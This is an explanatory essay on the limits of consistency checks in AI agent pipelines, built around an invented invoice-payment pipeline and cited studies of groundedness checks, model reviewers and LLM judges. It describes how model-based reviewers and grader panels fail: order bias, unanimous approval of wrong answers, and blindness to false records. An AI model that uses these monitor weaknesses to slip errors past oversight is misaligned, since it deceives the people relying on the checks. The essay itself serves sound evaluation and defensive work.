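# Why consistency checks cannot certify truth in AI agent pipelines

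## Agent pipelines, records and the difference between consistency and correctness

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools, reading the results and acting on them. The tools might be a database search, a document reader or a payment system. In its account of an international testing exercise, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines agents in much the same way, as systems that reason through problems, plan, use tools and carry out tasks. For routine work, organisations often place agents in a pipeline, a fixed sequence of agents, tools and checks that each piece of work passes through.

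Many checks in these pipelines compare two pieces of stored information, and the work continues if they agree. This agreement means the information is consistent, but not necessarily true, so anyone who relies on a pipeline has to decide how far consistency is evidence of truth.

### An invoice pipeline

Take a furniture company that receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month and pays them through a pipeline with five steps:

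1. An agent opens the invoice and extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account.
2. Software compares the amount with the purchase order, the document with which the company ordered the goods. It compares the name and the account with the supplier file, the company's own database of the firms it buys from and the accounts it pays.
3. A second language model reviews the whole case and approves it or holds it for a person.
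4. A payment tool sends the money.
5. The pipeline writes a log of what happened at each step.

The company is invented, but developers are building systems like this. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for capturing invoices, validating them against purchase orders and contracts, spotting duplicates and executing payments. *Agent Gym* (2026) describes a single agent that takes each document through nine stages. It classifies the document, extracts the data, runs four phases of validation, converts the line items to standard categories, produces a decision and writes an audit log. Every stage produces a numbered file, so an auditor can trace the steps from invoice to decision.

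A *record* is any stored statement that the pipeline reads or writes, such as the invoice, the purchase order, each row of the supplier file or the log. An *extraction* is a value or claim that a model has taken from a record, such as "amount: $4,200". *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) describes a common extraction method. The model receives the invoice text, a list of the fields the company wants (a schema), and an instruction to fill in only those fields and leave missing ones empty. The output has a predictable format that other software can easily use, but the right field can still contain the wrong number.

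A *reference* is what a check compares an output with. In the furniture company, the purchase order is the reference for the amount and the supplier file is the reference for the bank account. A *consistency check* tests only whether records, extractions and outputs agree with each other or obey stated rules. The second model's review is a consistency check as long as it works from the same invoice, purchase order and supplier file. *Agent Gym* lists a checksum on the supplier's tax number under "external validation", but this is also a consistency check, because it tests only whether a sum over the digits comes out a certain way, and a made-up number can pass.

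*Correctness* means that a claim matches the state of the world it describes. *Ground truth* is information about that state obtained independently of the claim being tested. For example, to check that an account belongs to a certain supplier, calling the supplier on a number from an old signed contract yields ground truth. Calling the number printed on the invoice does not, because anyone who forged the account details could have forged the number too.

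### Four invoices

Consistency and correctness can occur together or separately. For each invoice below, the claim at issue is that the company owes the supplier the stated amount and that the listed account belongs to the supplier. The payment depends on this claim.

| Invoice | What the records hold | State of the world | Consistent? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timber | Invoice and purchase order both give $4,200; invoice and supplier file give the same account | The company owes $4,200 and the account is the timber merchant's | Yes | Yes |
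| Hinges | Extraction gives $18,600; purchase order gives $1,860 | The company owes $1,860 | No | No |
| Varnish | Invoice gives account 40-17-3391; supplier file gives 40173391 | Both are the varnish maker's one account | No | Yes |
| Fabric | Invoice and supplier file both give account 55208814 | The account belongs to a fraudster | Yes | No |

The model added a zero when it read the hinge invoice, and the comparison with the purchase order stopped an overpayment of $16,740. Consistency checks are good at catching this kind of error. The software also stopped the varnish invoice, because it compares account numbers character by character and the hyphens prevented a match. Someone in accounts lost a few minutes to this false alarm, which the software would avoid if it stripped out punctuation before comparing.

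The company pays the fabric invoice, but the money goes to a thief. Some weeks earlier, a person posing as the fabric supplier had asked the company to update the supplier's bank details, and a clerk had changed the supplier file. The same person then sent a copy of a genuine invoice with the new account on it. The model extracts the account correctly from the invoice, the software finds it in the supplier file, and the second model reviews a case in which everything matches.

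Baltimore's city government lost money this way with people doing the checking. According to CBS News' *Baltimore lost $800,000 in vendor payment fraud scheme, inspector general finds*, the fraudster submitted a fake supplier contact form in December 2024 and later tricked accounts payable staff into changing a vendor's bank details. The city recovered $721,236 of the $1.52 million diverted, leaving it $803,384 short. After the change, the payment details would have matched the vendor's entry.

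Database theorists described this limit long before anyone built agents. C. J. Date explained it in 2001 in BRCommunity's *The Question of Meaning*, using a supplier table with three rules. A supplier's status must be between 0 and 100, it must be 20 if the supplier is in London, and no two suppliers may share a number. Suppose a user enters a new supplier with the number S6, the name Smith, status 50 and the city Rome. The database software can confirm that the row breaks no rules, but it cannot check whether there is a supplier named Smith in Rome. Once the row is accepted, the software treats it as true. The sum of a table's rules, which Date calls its formal meaning, only approximates its interpretation, which is what users take the table to mean about actual suppliers in actual cities.

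The rules are still useful. If the user had typed London and 50, the software would have refused the row, because London requires 20. But the refusal would show only that the city and the status cannot both be right, not which of them is wrong.

Database Debunkings (2017), a website on relational theory, extends the point to everything that software derives from a database. It compares stored rows to axioms and query results to theorems. If the rows are true, the results must be true as well, but the software cannot tell whether the rows are true. Likewise, an agent that reasons flawlessly from the supplier file will reach true conclusions if the file is accurate, but it cannot tell whether it is.

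### Facts that records make true and facts that records report

Correctness means agreement with the world, but the world includes records, and for these the difference between correctness and consistency narrows. The Society of American Archivists' dictionary, in its entry for *dispositive record*, distinguishes records that bring about an action from records that prove an action took place. InterPARES, a research project on preserving electronic records, defines a dispositive record as one whose written form is "the essence and substance of the act". A signed contract is an example. A delivery note, by contrast, records that a lorry came, and is false if no lorry came.

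A customer's bank balance is a fact created by the bank's own ledger. When a bank grants a loan, it credits the amount to the customer's account, and the Bundesbank's *How money is created* explains that the bank can create money just by making that accounting entry. So if an agent reports a balance that matches the bank's ledger, the balance is correct, and there is no separate stock of cash to check it against.

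Philosophers have disagreed about whether the entry *is* the money. John Searle once held that a trace on a computer disk could be money. Barry Smith objected that the trace only represents money, and Searle conceded the point in their 2003 exchange, *The Construction of Social Reality*. In *The Social Ontology of Money* (2024), Hindriks accepts both that electronic money exists because of electronic records and that the records merely represent it. The answer hardly matters to someone checking a balance, since on either view the bank's records and the rules around them determine what the customer has.

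However, a ledger entry settles a debt only if the bank made it in accordance with its rules and the law, and a person may need to check that it did. Citigroup once credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account* reports that two employees missed the error, a third caught it an hour and a half after the payment was processed, and the bank reversed the entry several hours later. In a statement carried by The Independent, Citi called it an "inputting error between two Citi ledger accounts". An agent that read the ledger during those hours could have reported the entry truthfully but would have been badly wrong about what the bank owed.

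The land register in England and Wales creates some facts and only records others. Under section 58 of the Land Registration Act 2002, headed *Conclusiveness*, the law treats a registered owner as holding the legal title "as a result of the registration", even if they would not otherwise hold it. The *Land Registration Act 2002 Explanatory Notes* explain that someone who becomes the registered owner through a forged transfer still gets the legal title, provided they have met the other registration requirements. The register therefore makes it true that this person holds the title today, but it does not make the signature on the transfer genuine. The person could still lose the title, because, as Colby points out in *Land registration in retrospect*, registered titles are not indefeasible and the courts can correct the register.

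For facts that a record makes true, then, agreement with the right record is correctness, but an agent can agree with the wrong one. *TRACE* (2026) describes a case in which an agent handles a $45,000 consulting invoice. The vendor is approved and low-risk, and the purchase order is for exactly $45,000, so the agent concludes that the invoice satisfies the matching test. But the agent is following a written procedure with an out-of-date threshold. Since October 2024, company policy has required the procurement department to review any invoice over $25,000. The current policy determines whether a review is necessary, and the agent's conclusion agrees only with an old version. The vendor's row contains a field marking the firm for procurement review, and the purchase order shows procurement approval as pending. A consistency check covers only the points that somebody chose to compare, and the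 old procedure did not include checking the vendor's field, so the agent ignored the warning.

The furniture company's case includes both kinds of fact. The purchase order makes it true that the company ordered 40 rolls of fabric at a given price. The supplier file makes it true that the fabric firm is an approved supplier, if approval only requires an authorised entry there. Whether the rolls arrived depends on what happened at the warehouse, which records can only report.

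The bank account is the deceptive case because the supplier file is authoritative for approvals, but its entry for who holds account 55208814 only records what somebody once told a clerk. The bank where the account is held has the definitive record, and the pipeline never consults it.

### Certifying and giving evidence

To *certify* an output is to bound the chance that it is wrong without trusting the inputs. In symbols, a check certifies at level *ε* if

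P(output is wrong | check passes) ≤ *ε*

and if this holds whether or not the invoices, purchase orders and supplier file are accurate. Consistency checks cannot do this. Their verdict depends only on the records, and the same records can exist whether the claim in them is true or false.

Consistency checks also cannot certify facts that a record creates, such as who holds a bank account. Agreement with the bank's ledger would prove who the holder is, but a pipeline usually has only a copy, a statement or a tool's answer. The match between this material and the live ledger is itself only reported, so a check that assumes it relies on an unverified input.

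If the supplier file is known to be 99.9 per cent accurate, a bound may well follow. But that bound depends on someone having measured the file's accuracy, perhaps by telephoning a sample of suppliers. If nobody measured it, the figure is an assumption.

Consistency checks can find errors and provide evidence of correctness. A failed check shows that at least one of the two records is wrong, once someone has confirmed that they concern the same fact and differ in more than format. A passed check is evidence that an invoice is correct if wrong invoices fail the check more often than correct ones.

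Suppose 300 of the 10,000 invoices in March are wrong. The checks stop 400 invoices, and staff find that 240 have real errors and 160 are false alarms. That leaves 60 wrong invoices among the 9,600 that passed. The chance that a given invoice was wrong was 3 per cent before the checks and is about 0.6 per cent for one that passed, so the company has good reason to keep running them.

Now suppose that in April a fraud ring gets false accounts into the supplier file and sends matching invoices, so that 600 of the passed invoices are wrong. Everything else is the same as in March. The chance of error in a passed invoice is now 6.25 per cent, ten times what it was, but the pipeline still records 400 invoices stopped and 9,600 passed, the same as in March.

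## Listing the checks and what each one compares

The first task for anyone deciding how far to trust a pipeline is to list its checks and write down five things about each one:

- what the check reads
- what its reference is
- who wrote that reference
- which errors it must catch
- which errors it must pass

A check compares an output with a reference, so it catches any error that makes the two disagree. It misses errors that appear in both, and errors in anything it doesn't read.

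The furniture company's bank account check compares the account number that the model extracted from the invoice with the number that a clerk entered in the supplier file. It will catch a misread digit, and it will catch a forged invoice as long as the supplier file is still accurate. But it will pass the fabric invoice, because the fraudster's account is in both places, and it will pass an invoice for goods that never arrived, because it doesn't look at deliveries.

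The author of the reference is worth recording because someone who can write both the invoice and the reference can make them agree.

### Format and range rules

The simplest checks compare a value with a rule about which values are allowed. *An agentic framework for gravitational-wave counterpart association in the multi-messenger era* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such check in GW-Eyes, an agent that helps astronomers search for light from the collisions of stars and black holes that produce gravitational waves. GW-Eyes reads notices that observers write in ordinary prose and extracts the position of each new source of light and its redshift, which indicates its distance. If the extracted redshift is negative, the software keeps the entry out of the database and raises an alert.

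One check compares the value the model extracts with a rule that the developers wrote. The rule would catch a stray minus sign. But if a notice gives a redshift of 0.03 and the model extracts 0.3, the rule would accept the value, even though the error puts the source roughly ten times too far away.

Li, Li and Cheng (2026), in *Canonical Procedural Actions*, applied a longer list of rules. They used a language model to label what customer-service agents did in 244 retail conversations, such as retrieving an order or asking the customer to choose a product. This produced 4,058 records, each of which names an action and points to the events in the conversation where it happened. Software then tested whether:

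- it could parse every record
- each label that the model had matched to the 24-entry codebook was really in it
- every record had its own identifier
- the events that each record pointed to existed
- the events listed as the agent's actions were the agent's, and in the right order
- any conversations reserved for later evaluation had slipped in

All 4,058 records passed. Li and colleagues say passing means the records conform to the specified format but does not make a label "a human-validated truth".

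The label "execute authorized mutation" means that the agent made an authorised change to an order or account. The model gave this label to 368 records. The rules confirm that the label is in the codebook and that the agent did something at that point in the conversation, but they don't test whether anybody authorised the change.

### Arithmetic between fields

An arithmetic check on an invoice tests whether each quantity times its unit price equals the line total, and whether the line totals plus tax equal the amount due. Suppose an invoice lists 40 rolls of fabric at $90 each and $360 in tax, for a total of $3,960. If the model reads 40 as 48, the calculated total is $4,680 and the check fails, though it can't show which number is wrong.

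An arithmetic check on an invoice compares each number with the other numbers on the same page, all of which the issuer wrote. It therefore passes any invoice that adds up, even if the invoice is forged or lists 40 rolls when the lorry brought 30.

Checking that the line items add up to the stated total is useless if the model supplies one of the numbers itself. If the model finds no total on the page and fills one in by adding up the lines, that total will always pass. This is a good reason for the common instruction to leave missing fields empty.

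### Groundedness and citation checks

A groundedness check tests whether a source supports the claim attributed to it. The most basic version tests only whether the source exists, and even that can catch many errors.

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, later examined the report's 45 citations, and Going Concern's *KPMG redefines excellence in the age of AI* quotes the results. Only five citations accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 gave paraphrased titles or fake details for a real source, and the other 12 were too vague or flawed to judge. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), the pattern suggested that someone had used an AI research tool without verifying its output, but nobody has confirmed which system KPMG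 used or how much of the work it did.

Looking up each title, author and date would have exposed errors like these with little effort. It would have helped less with the report's claims about other organisations. KPMG withdrew the report after several of them, including UBS and Britain's National Health Service, said its claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading, as The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* describes. A real article could have made the same false claims, and a citation to it would have passed this check.

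More demanding checks compare the claim with the content of the source. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends one in *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation*, its guidance for companies that build agents. Software scores each output against text the developer provides, called the "reference context", and rejects or flags any output that scores below a threshold. AWS suggests higher thresholds where safety is at stake. It also recommends running the check before anything enters the agent's memory, because other agents will treat what they find there as fact.

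Checking the output against its context should catch a fact the model made up, but it will pass a false statement the model copied faithfully from that context. If the context includes entries from memory, later outputs are checked against any false entry that got through earlier. AWS warns that the next agent's output will then look consistent with the false premise.

Gupta (2026), in *VERITYGATE*, built a groundedness check that uses no language model. In his test case, an optimisation program works out the best set of credit cards for a household's spending, and a language model writes the explanation. For every claim, the model must also list the evidence records, names and numbers that it relied on. Ordinary software then applies four tests, which Gupta calls gates:

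1. Each evidence record on the list exists in the optimiser's output.
2. Each name is on a list of allowed names taken from that output.
3. Each number is on a similar list of allowed numbers.
4. The evidence is of the right type for the claim. For example, a claim that a card is worth its fee must cite a break-even calculation.

To see how well this worked, Gupta asked three people to judge 25 claims against the same evidence. On four of them, all three accepted the claim and the software rejected it. The main reason was that the software compares numbers character by character, so 2400.0 did not match 2400.00. The furniture company's software made the same mistake with the hyphens in the varnish maker's account number. Software that compares this way counts some correct values as errors. Before any correction, Gupta's software found 388 number errors in 150 explanations by the small model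 GPT-4o mini, including correct values in the wrong format.

The software also passed one claim that all three people rejected. The claim's text, which the customer reads, mentioned "general purchases", a name that was not on the allowed list. The gates check only the model's own lists of names and numbers, and the model had left those empty, so the software had nothing to compare.

The third gate tests whether a number is on the allowed list, but not whether it belongs to the card in the sentence, so one card's fee could pass as another's. Gupta warns companies not to present the label "verified" as a guarantee of complete factual accuracy.

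### False claims with matching citations

*DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. It tests what happens when a claim is false but its source supports it.

Each of the 15 hand-assembled pairs has a true claim and a false claim on the same topic, each with a web page that supports it. In one pair, the true claim is that modern cars using synthetic oil can go 7,500 to 10,000 miles between oil changes, and the false one is that drivers must change the oil every 3,000 miles. Other pairs concern the moon landings, homeopathy and the shape of the Earth.

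The researchers then made up batches of 15 claims and raised the share of false ones from zero to 100 per cent. They ran each batch through two scoring systems.

The first check was a citation-alignment score from DeepResearch Bench. The benchmark retrieves the page a claim cites, and a language model judges whether the page supports the claim.

The second was DREAM's own factuality score, which ignores the citation. A language model writes neutral search queries, such as "current inflation rate" instead of "inflation dropped to 2%", so that the search is less likely to return only pages that agree with the claim. The system collects passages for and against the claim, and a model labels the claim as supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable. If *S*, *P* and *C* are the numbers of supported, partially supported and contradicted claims, the score is

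F = (S + ½P) / (S + P + C)

Unverifiable claims don't count either way.

As the share of false claims rose, the factuality score fell in a nearly straight line, but the citation-alignment score stayed at about 100 per cent, even when every claim was false.

The experiment shows that a citation check can miss well-cited falsehoods, but 15 pairs are too few to show how often these occur in real reports. The researchers also chose pages that would satisfy a citation check, so the flat line is a result of the design.

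The test of the factuality score was probably easy too. Many of the false claims are famous myths, and plenty of web pages refute them. A search would help much less with an obscure claim, such as who holds a particular bank account.

The factuality score also compares claims with records, in this case whatever pages the search returns. Ben Avraham and colleagues list retrieval bias among their limitations. In the cryptocurrency pair, the false claim, from a 2019 study, is that about 46 per cent of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity. The true claim, from the analytics firm Chainalysis, is that illicit activity makes up less than 1 per cent of cryptocurrency transaction volume. Both are published estimates, and they don't strictly contradict each other, because the first counts bitcoin transactions and the second measures the volume of all cryptocurrencies. A score that favours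 the second figure shows that the retrieved pages agree with it.

Still, searching widely is better than reading only the page the agent chose to cite. The two kinds of score can also diverge on real reports. Of the three open-source research agents tested, LangChain's had the best citation score (15.9 out of 100) and the worst factuality score (44.6). Smolagents' had the best factuality score (58.2) but a citation score of only 4.8, mainly because it rarely cited anything.

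### Reconciliation between databases

Reconciliation compares what two or more databases hold about the same thing. The furniture company does this on a small scale when it compares invoices with purchase orders. *EHR2Trace* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does it on a very large scale with hospital records.

EHR2Trace converts patient records into two standard formats that researchers use to study patients and train medical AI. The team used it to convert 846.4 million events from three collections of records, and ran 55 checks on the results. Some compare the output with its source, testing whether the software has accounted for every row of the original data and whether each event links back to the row it came from. Others compare patient identifiers and times with separately stored copies, or test the structure of the output and the order of events. When a language model has suggested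 a standard code for a medical term, a check compares the suggestion with a human reviewer's recorded decision.

Of the 55 checks, 21 are "cross-layer" checks, which compare the finished data with evidence stored elsewhere. For example, one tests whether a patient with a recorded death in the intermediate data also has one in the published table. Another tests whether a term has the same code in both output formats.

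To test the checks, the team planted 28 faults. The full set of checks caught all 28, but the 34 checks that aren't cross-layer caught only 13 on their own. The team targeted errors that simpler methods miss, so the gap is probably larger than it would be for random faults. The perfect score is also weak evidence that the checks would catch faults nobody thought to plant, and the team suggests using error collections from independent sources as a next step. Still, the result shows that comparing databases can catch errors that rules within a single database miss.

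All these comparisons start from the hospital's records. If a nurse entered a dose in the wrong patient's chart, both output formats would contain the same mistake, so they would agree. Yang and colleagues say that validation establishes consistency with declared rules and reference information. They leave it to the data's owners and medical experts to judge whether the source is complete and what it means clinically.

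The team itself also wrote part of the reference. In the University of Colorado's records, a column of temperatures is labeled Celsius, but the values looked like Fahrenheit, so the team told the software to treat them as Fahrenheit. That was reasonable, but a check that uses this setting compares the data with the team's interpretation.

Times raise a similar problem. EHR2Trace stores both when something happened and when doctors could have known about it. If a hospital didn't record the second time, the software substitutes the first. It did this for 99.8 per cent of the timed events in the Colorado data, and the data still passed every check that applied. The software flags these substituted times so researchers can leave those events out.

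It also marks a check as skipped if there is nothing for it to read. VERITYGATE could have used the same rule for the claim with empty lists.

Reconciliation can also produce false alarms. One check failed on a large public dataset because 12 laboratory codes seemed to mix different kinds of units, but the team found that these were different ways of writing the same quantity.

### Repeated extraction

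Another way to check an extraction is to repeat it. In GW-Eyes, a second model independently extracts the position and redshift from the observers' notice, and can do so several times. The software writes the entry to the database only if the results agree. Otherwise it rejects the entry and raises an alert.

This check compares separate readings of the same notice, so it catches a slip that happens in one reading and not in the others. It misses typing mistakes in the notice itself and any misreading that every attempt shares, perhaps because the notice is ambiguous.

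Li and colleagues measured this kind of agreement by having the same model label the same 32 conversations in two separate runs. The runs produced 499 and 491 records, and 486 records from each run matched in both label and place in the conversation, an overlap of 2 × 486 / (499 + 491), or 0.982. The overlap dropped to 0.798 when matching records also had to cite the same supporting events, because the two runs often reached the same label from different evidence.

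The researchers then replaced all 24 labels with a single one, and the overlap rose slightly, to 0.986, even though the labels no longer distinguished anything. They conclude that perfect agreement does not rule out shared omissions, shared mislabelling or insufficient evidence. Insufficient evidence was a real possibility in their test, because the model saw only 110 characters of each tool result.

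### Review by a second model

In the AWS guidance, a second model reviews important outputs after the scoring step. It gets the original context, the agent's output and evaluation instructions, and reports how confident it is in the output. This reviewer can catch contradictions and unsupported claims that simple filters miss. But it checks the output against the same context the scoring step used, so an error in that context can get past both. A panel of models has the same problem if they all read the same files.

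Giving the reviewer no reference is worse. Gupta asked GPT-4o to compare pairs of explanations for the same credit card recommendation, without showing it the optimiser's evidence. A model had written one explanation in each pair from a short summary and the other with access to that evidence, and the software had removed any claims in the second that failed its gates. GPT-4o judged 150 pairs twice, once in each order. It chose whichever explanation came first in 83 per cent of the 300 comparisons, and in 66 per cent of pairs it changed its verdict when the order changed. On average it preferred the explanations written without the full evidence. Gupta had asked it to consider faithfulness, but it had almost nothing to compare the explanations with.

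### The list for the invoice pipeline

The furniture company already compares amounts with purchase orders and accounts with the supplier file, and has a second model review each case. Suppose it adds the four other types of check. The table below lists them all except checks on the log, which concern what the pipeline did. Where a model makes the comparison, the "must catch" column lists what the model would catch if it made no mistakes.

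| Check | Reads | Reference | Who wrote the reference | Must catch | Must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range | Extracted fields | Rules for each field | The developers | A negative amount; an account number with a digit missing | A wrong account number of the right length |
| Arithmetic | Quantities, prices, tax and total | The other numbers on the invoice | Whoever issued the invoice | One misread number | A forged invoice that adds up |
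| Groundedness | Extracted fields and the invoice text | The invoice text | Whoever issued the invoice | A value that the model made up | A false value printed on the invoice |
| Repeated extraction | Two extractions from one invoice | The second extraction | A model, reading what the issuer wrote | A slip in one reading | A misreading that both share; a false value on the invoice |
| Amount against order | Extracted amount | Purchase order | The company's buyer | The extra zero on the hinge invoice | A bill for goods that the company ordered but never received |
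| Name and account against file | Extracted name and account | Supplier file | A clerk, using details from the supplier or an impostor | A forged account on the invoice, if the file is accurate | The fraudster's account on the fabric invoice |
| Second model's review | The whole case | Invoice, purchase order and supplier file | The issuer, the buyer and the clerk | A description of goods that doesn't match the order | Any false statement on which the three records agree |

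The "who wrote" column shows that three of the seven checks depend on what the issuer put on the invoice. They help catch a model's mistakes, but a competent forger will get past all three.

None of the listed checks uses delivery records, so the company could pay for goods that never came. Many companies deal with this by adding the warehouse's receipt to the comparison, making it what accountants call a three-way match. The receipt would then need its own entry under "who wrote the reference".

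### The conditional guarantee

A comparison is sound if it accepts only outputs that agree with the reference. If the comparison is sound and the reference is right, an output that passes any check in the table is right on the point compared. For a range rule, this means only that the value is within the range.

It follows that a wrong output can pass only if the reference is wrong or the comparison is unsound. In symbols, for errors on the point compared,

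P(output wrong | check passes) ≤ P(reference wrong | check passes) + P(comparison unsound | check passes)

The fabric invoice got through because the reference was wrong, and the claim about "general purchases" got through VERITYGATE because the comparison was unsound. Mistakenly rejecting 2400.0 wastes time but doesn't let an error through.

Developers can reduce the chance of an unsound comparison by testing the software on pairs of values they already know to match or differ. They can't find out how often the reference is wrong by repeating the same check. VERITYGATE's gates take the optimiser's output as given, and Gupta relies on a separate validation with data from 1,000 real households for evidence that the output is good.

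## Why agreement alone cannot settle what is true

If the furniture company doubts its supplier file, it might add a second reviewer, a stricter comparison or a panel of models that vote. If these checks use only the records the company already holds, they can't show whether the file is right about who owns an account, however good the models are.

### Same records, same verdict

The fabric invoice could have come about in two ways. In one, the fabric firm changed banks, asked the company to update the firm's bank details and now owns account 55208814. In the other, a fraudster sent the same request and owns the account. Suppose the request, the clerk's change to the supplier file and the invoice are identical in both cases.

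Call the two states of the world *w*₁ and *w*₂, and let *r*(*w*) be everything the pipeline can read when the world is in state *w*. Then:

1. A check's verdict depends only on what it reads, so the verdict is *c*(*r*(*w*)) for some function *c*.
2. The two states leave the same records, so *r*(*w*₁) = *r*(*w*₂).
3. Therefore *c*(*r*(*w*₁)) = *c*(*r*(*w*₂)), and the check gives the same verdict on the honest supplier and the thief.

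The function *c* can be elaborate, but even if a hundred models read the file, debate it and vote, the result is still a function of *r*. Language models often choose words partly at random, so a reviewer may approve the invoice on one run and hold it on the next, but the chance of approval is the same in both states.

A consistency check cannot certify an output if the records that pass it could also exist when the claim is false. If the records pass but the claim is false in every case that arrives, every passed output is wrong, so the check puts no limit on the chance of error. The exceptions are claims that the records settle by themselves, such as whether the line items on a page add up to the total on the same page.

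The argument applies only to states that leave identical records, and many frauds leave traces. For example, if the request comes from a web domain registered last week, a check that reads the registration date could tell the two states apart. So it often helps to add records, as long as their contents depend on the fact in question. Information from a reviewing model's training also counts as part of *r*. The training data may cover a large public company in detail, but it is unlikely to show who opened account 55208814 last month.

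When the records are the same, only a new observation or an assumption about how the records came about can favour one state over the other. Bayes' rule shows where each comes in:

P(*w*₁ | *r*) / P(*w*₂ | *r*) = [P(*w*₁) / P(*w*₂)] × [P(*r* | *w*₁) / P(*r* | *w*₂)]

If both states would certainly produce these records, the last factor is 1 and the records do not change the odds. The starting odds must come from another source, such as investigators. If they have found that one in 50 requests like this is fraudulent, the odds are 49 to 1 that the supplier is honest. Calling the supplier on a number from an old contract would provide a new observation, because the answer would probably differ between the two states.

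### What disagreement rules out

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel, who studies how to evaluate experts without an answer key, has built a logic on this difference. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel asks which scores a group of graders could have, given only their answers.

Suppose two graders answer the same ten yes/no items, and every item has a right answer. If they differ on four items, exactly one of them is right on each, which gives four correct answers in total. On the other six, they are both right or both wrong, which adds at most 12 correct answers. Together they score at most 16 out of 20, so at least one of them scores 80 per cent or less.

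If they never differ, they have the same score, but it could be anything from 0 to 10.

| Items on which they differ | Combined score out of 20 | Lower scorer gets at most | Higher scorer gets at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 to 16 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | exactly 10 | 5 | 5 |

In general, if the graders differ on *d* of *Q* items, their combined score is between *d* and 2*Q* − *d*. Each disagreement narrows the range by one at each end, because exactly one grader is right on that item.

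Logic can rule out some possibilities even for a single grader. Before we see any answers to a ten-item test, 286 combinations of three numbers are possible: how many items have the right answer "yes", how many of those the grader gets right, and how many of the "no" items the grader gets right. Suppose the grader says "yes" four times and "no" six times. If seven items are "yes" items and only one of the grader's "no" answers is right, the other five "no" answers must be on "yes" items, so the grader got exactly two "yes" items right. Applying this reasoning to every combination cuts the list from 286 to 35, but those 35 still include every total score from 0 to 10.

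When there are more than two possible answers, graders who disagree may both be wrong, but their disagreement still shows that at least one of them is. Corrada-Emmanuel applied this logic to 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders compare two chatbot answers and choose the first, the second or a tie. The graders were GPT-4 and the benchmark's authors. One called ten ties and the other called three. There are 351 ways to divide the 25 right answers among the three grades, and in every one, at least one grader was right no more than 46 per cent of the time on at least one grade.

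A company could use this as an alarm. If it requires every grader to be at least 50 per cent right on every grade, it can tell from these totals that at least one grader falls short, without reading any chatbot answers. But the alarm doesn't identify which grader, and the bound can be loose. The lowest accuracy in this test was about 14 per cent, measured against the majority view of human experts.

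An alarm that checks graders for consistency never goes off when they all agree, even if they are wrong. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) had three language models grade 281 answers that a fourth model had given to arithmetic problems. The three models unanimously marked 33 answers as correct, but 15 of those were wrong. The researchers could tell only because they had the true results, since the models' grades would have been the same for those 33 answers if all of them had been right.

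*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) treats a proposed answer key as just one more set of answers. If two graders agree well enough to avoid the alarm, but adding the key sets it off, either the graders or the key may be wrong. The questions may also have no right answers. Trusting the key requires a reason from outside the test, such as having worked through the arithmetic.

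### What the assumption of independent errors buys

People have estimated the accuracy of judges without an answer key for decades, but their methods rely on assumptions about how the judges make mistakes. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate the error rates of doctors who had assessed the same patients. The method starts with a guess about each patient's true condition, perhaps the majority view. It uses those guesses to estimate how often each doctor errs, then revises them by giving more weight to the doctors who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

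The standard version assumes that judges' errors are independent given the truth. This means, among cases with the same right answer, learning that one judge got a case wrong doesn't change the chance that another judge got it wrong too.

With three judges, the calculation is simple if each is equally accurate on "yes" items and "no" items. Call the accuracies *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree at a rate of

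*A*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

If *g* = 2*a* − 1 for each judge, this becomes 2*A*₁₂ − 1 = *g*₁*g*₂. The other two pairs give *g*₁*g*₃ and *g*₂*g*₃. Multiplying the two products that contain *g*₁ and dividing by the third gives

*g*₁² = (*g*₁*g*₂)(*g*₁*g*₃) / (*g*₂*g*₃)

Suppose the three pairs of judges agree on 74, 66 and 62 per cent of a very large set of items. The products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so *g*₁² is 0.64 and *g*₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. The first judge is therefore right either 90 or 10 per cent of the time. The other two are right 80 and 70 per cent of the time in the first case, and 20 and 30 per cent in the second.

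Both solutions fit the votes equally well, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves every agreement rate unchanged. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues note that someone always has to decide between the two. Deciding may take very little ground truth. If someone looks up one item on which all three judges agreed and finds they were right, the odds favour the first solution by 84 to 1, since 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 is 84 times as large as 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3.

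The agreement rate between two judges isn't enough to determine how accurate each one is. A rate of 74 per cent fits accuracies of 90 and 80 per cent, but also 100 and 74. In 1980 S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed that two diagnostic tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of disease. They assumed that the tests' errors are independent and that each test has the same error rates in both populations. The six unknowns are then the two error rates of each test and the share of sick people in each population. Each population supplies three independent frequencies, so there are also six known quantities. As with the three judges, the solution is unique only up to swapping sick and healthy.

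The agreement formula above no longer works if the three judges' accuracy differs between "yes" and "no" items. There are then seven unknowns, and the frequencies of the eight possible voting patterns provide seven independent quantities. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, criticises an earlier published solution for assuming that independence justifies multiplying the judges' overall error rates. This is valid when accuracy doesn't depend on the right answer, but in general the rates must be multiplied separately for each kind of item.

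The votes can sometimes show that an assumption is false. If the first judge agreed with each of the other two on 90 per cent of items, and those two agreed with each other on 80 per cent, the formula would give the first judge an impossible accuracy of about 102 per cent. Either the errors wouldn't be independent or the judges wouldn't be equally accurate on both kinds of item.

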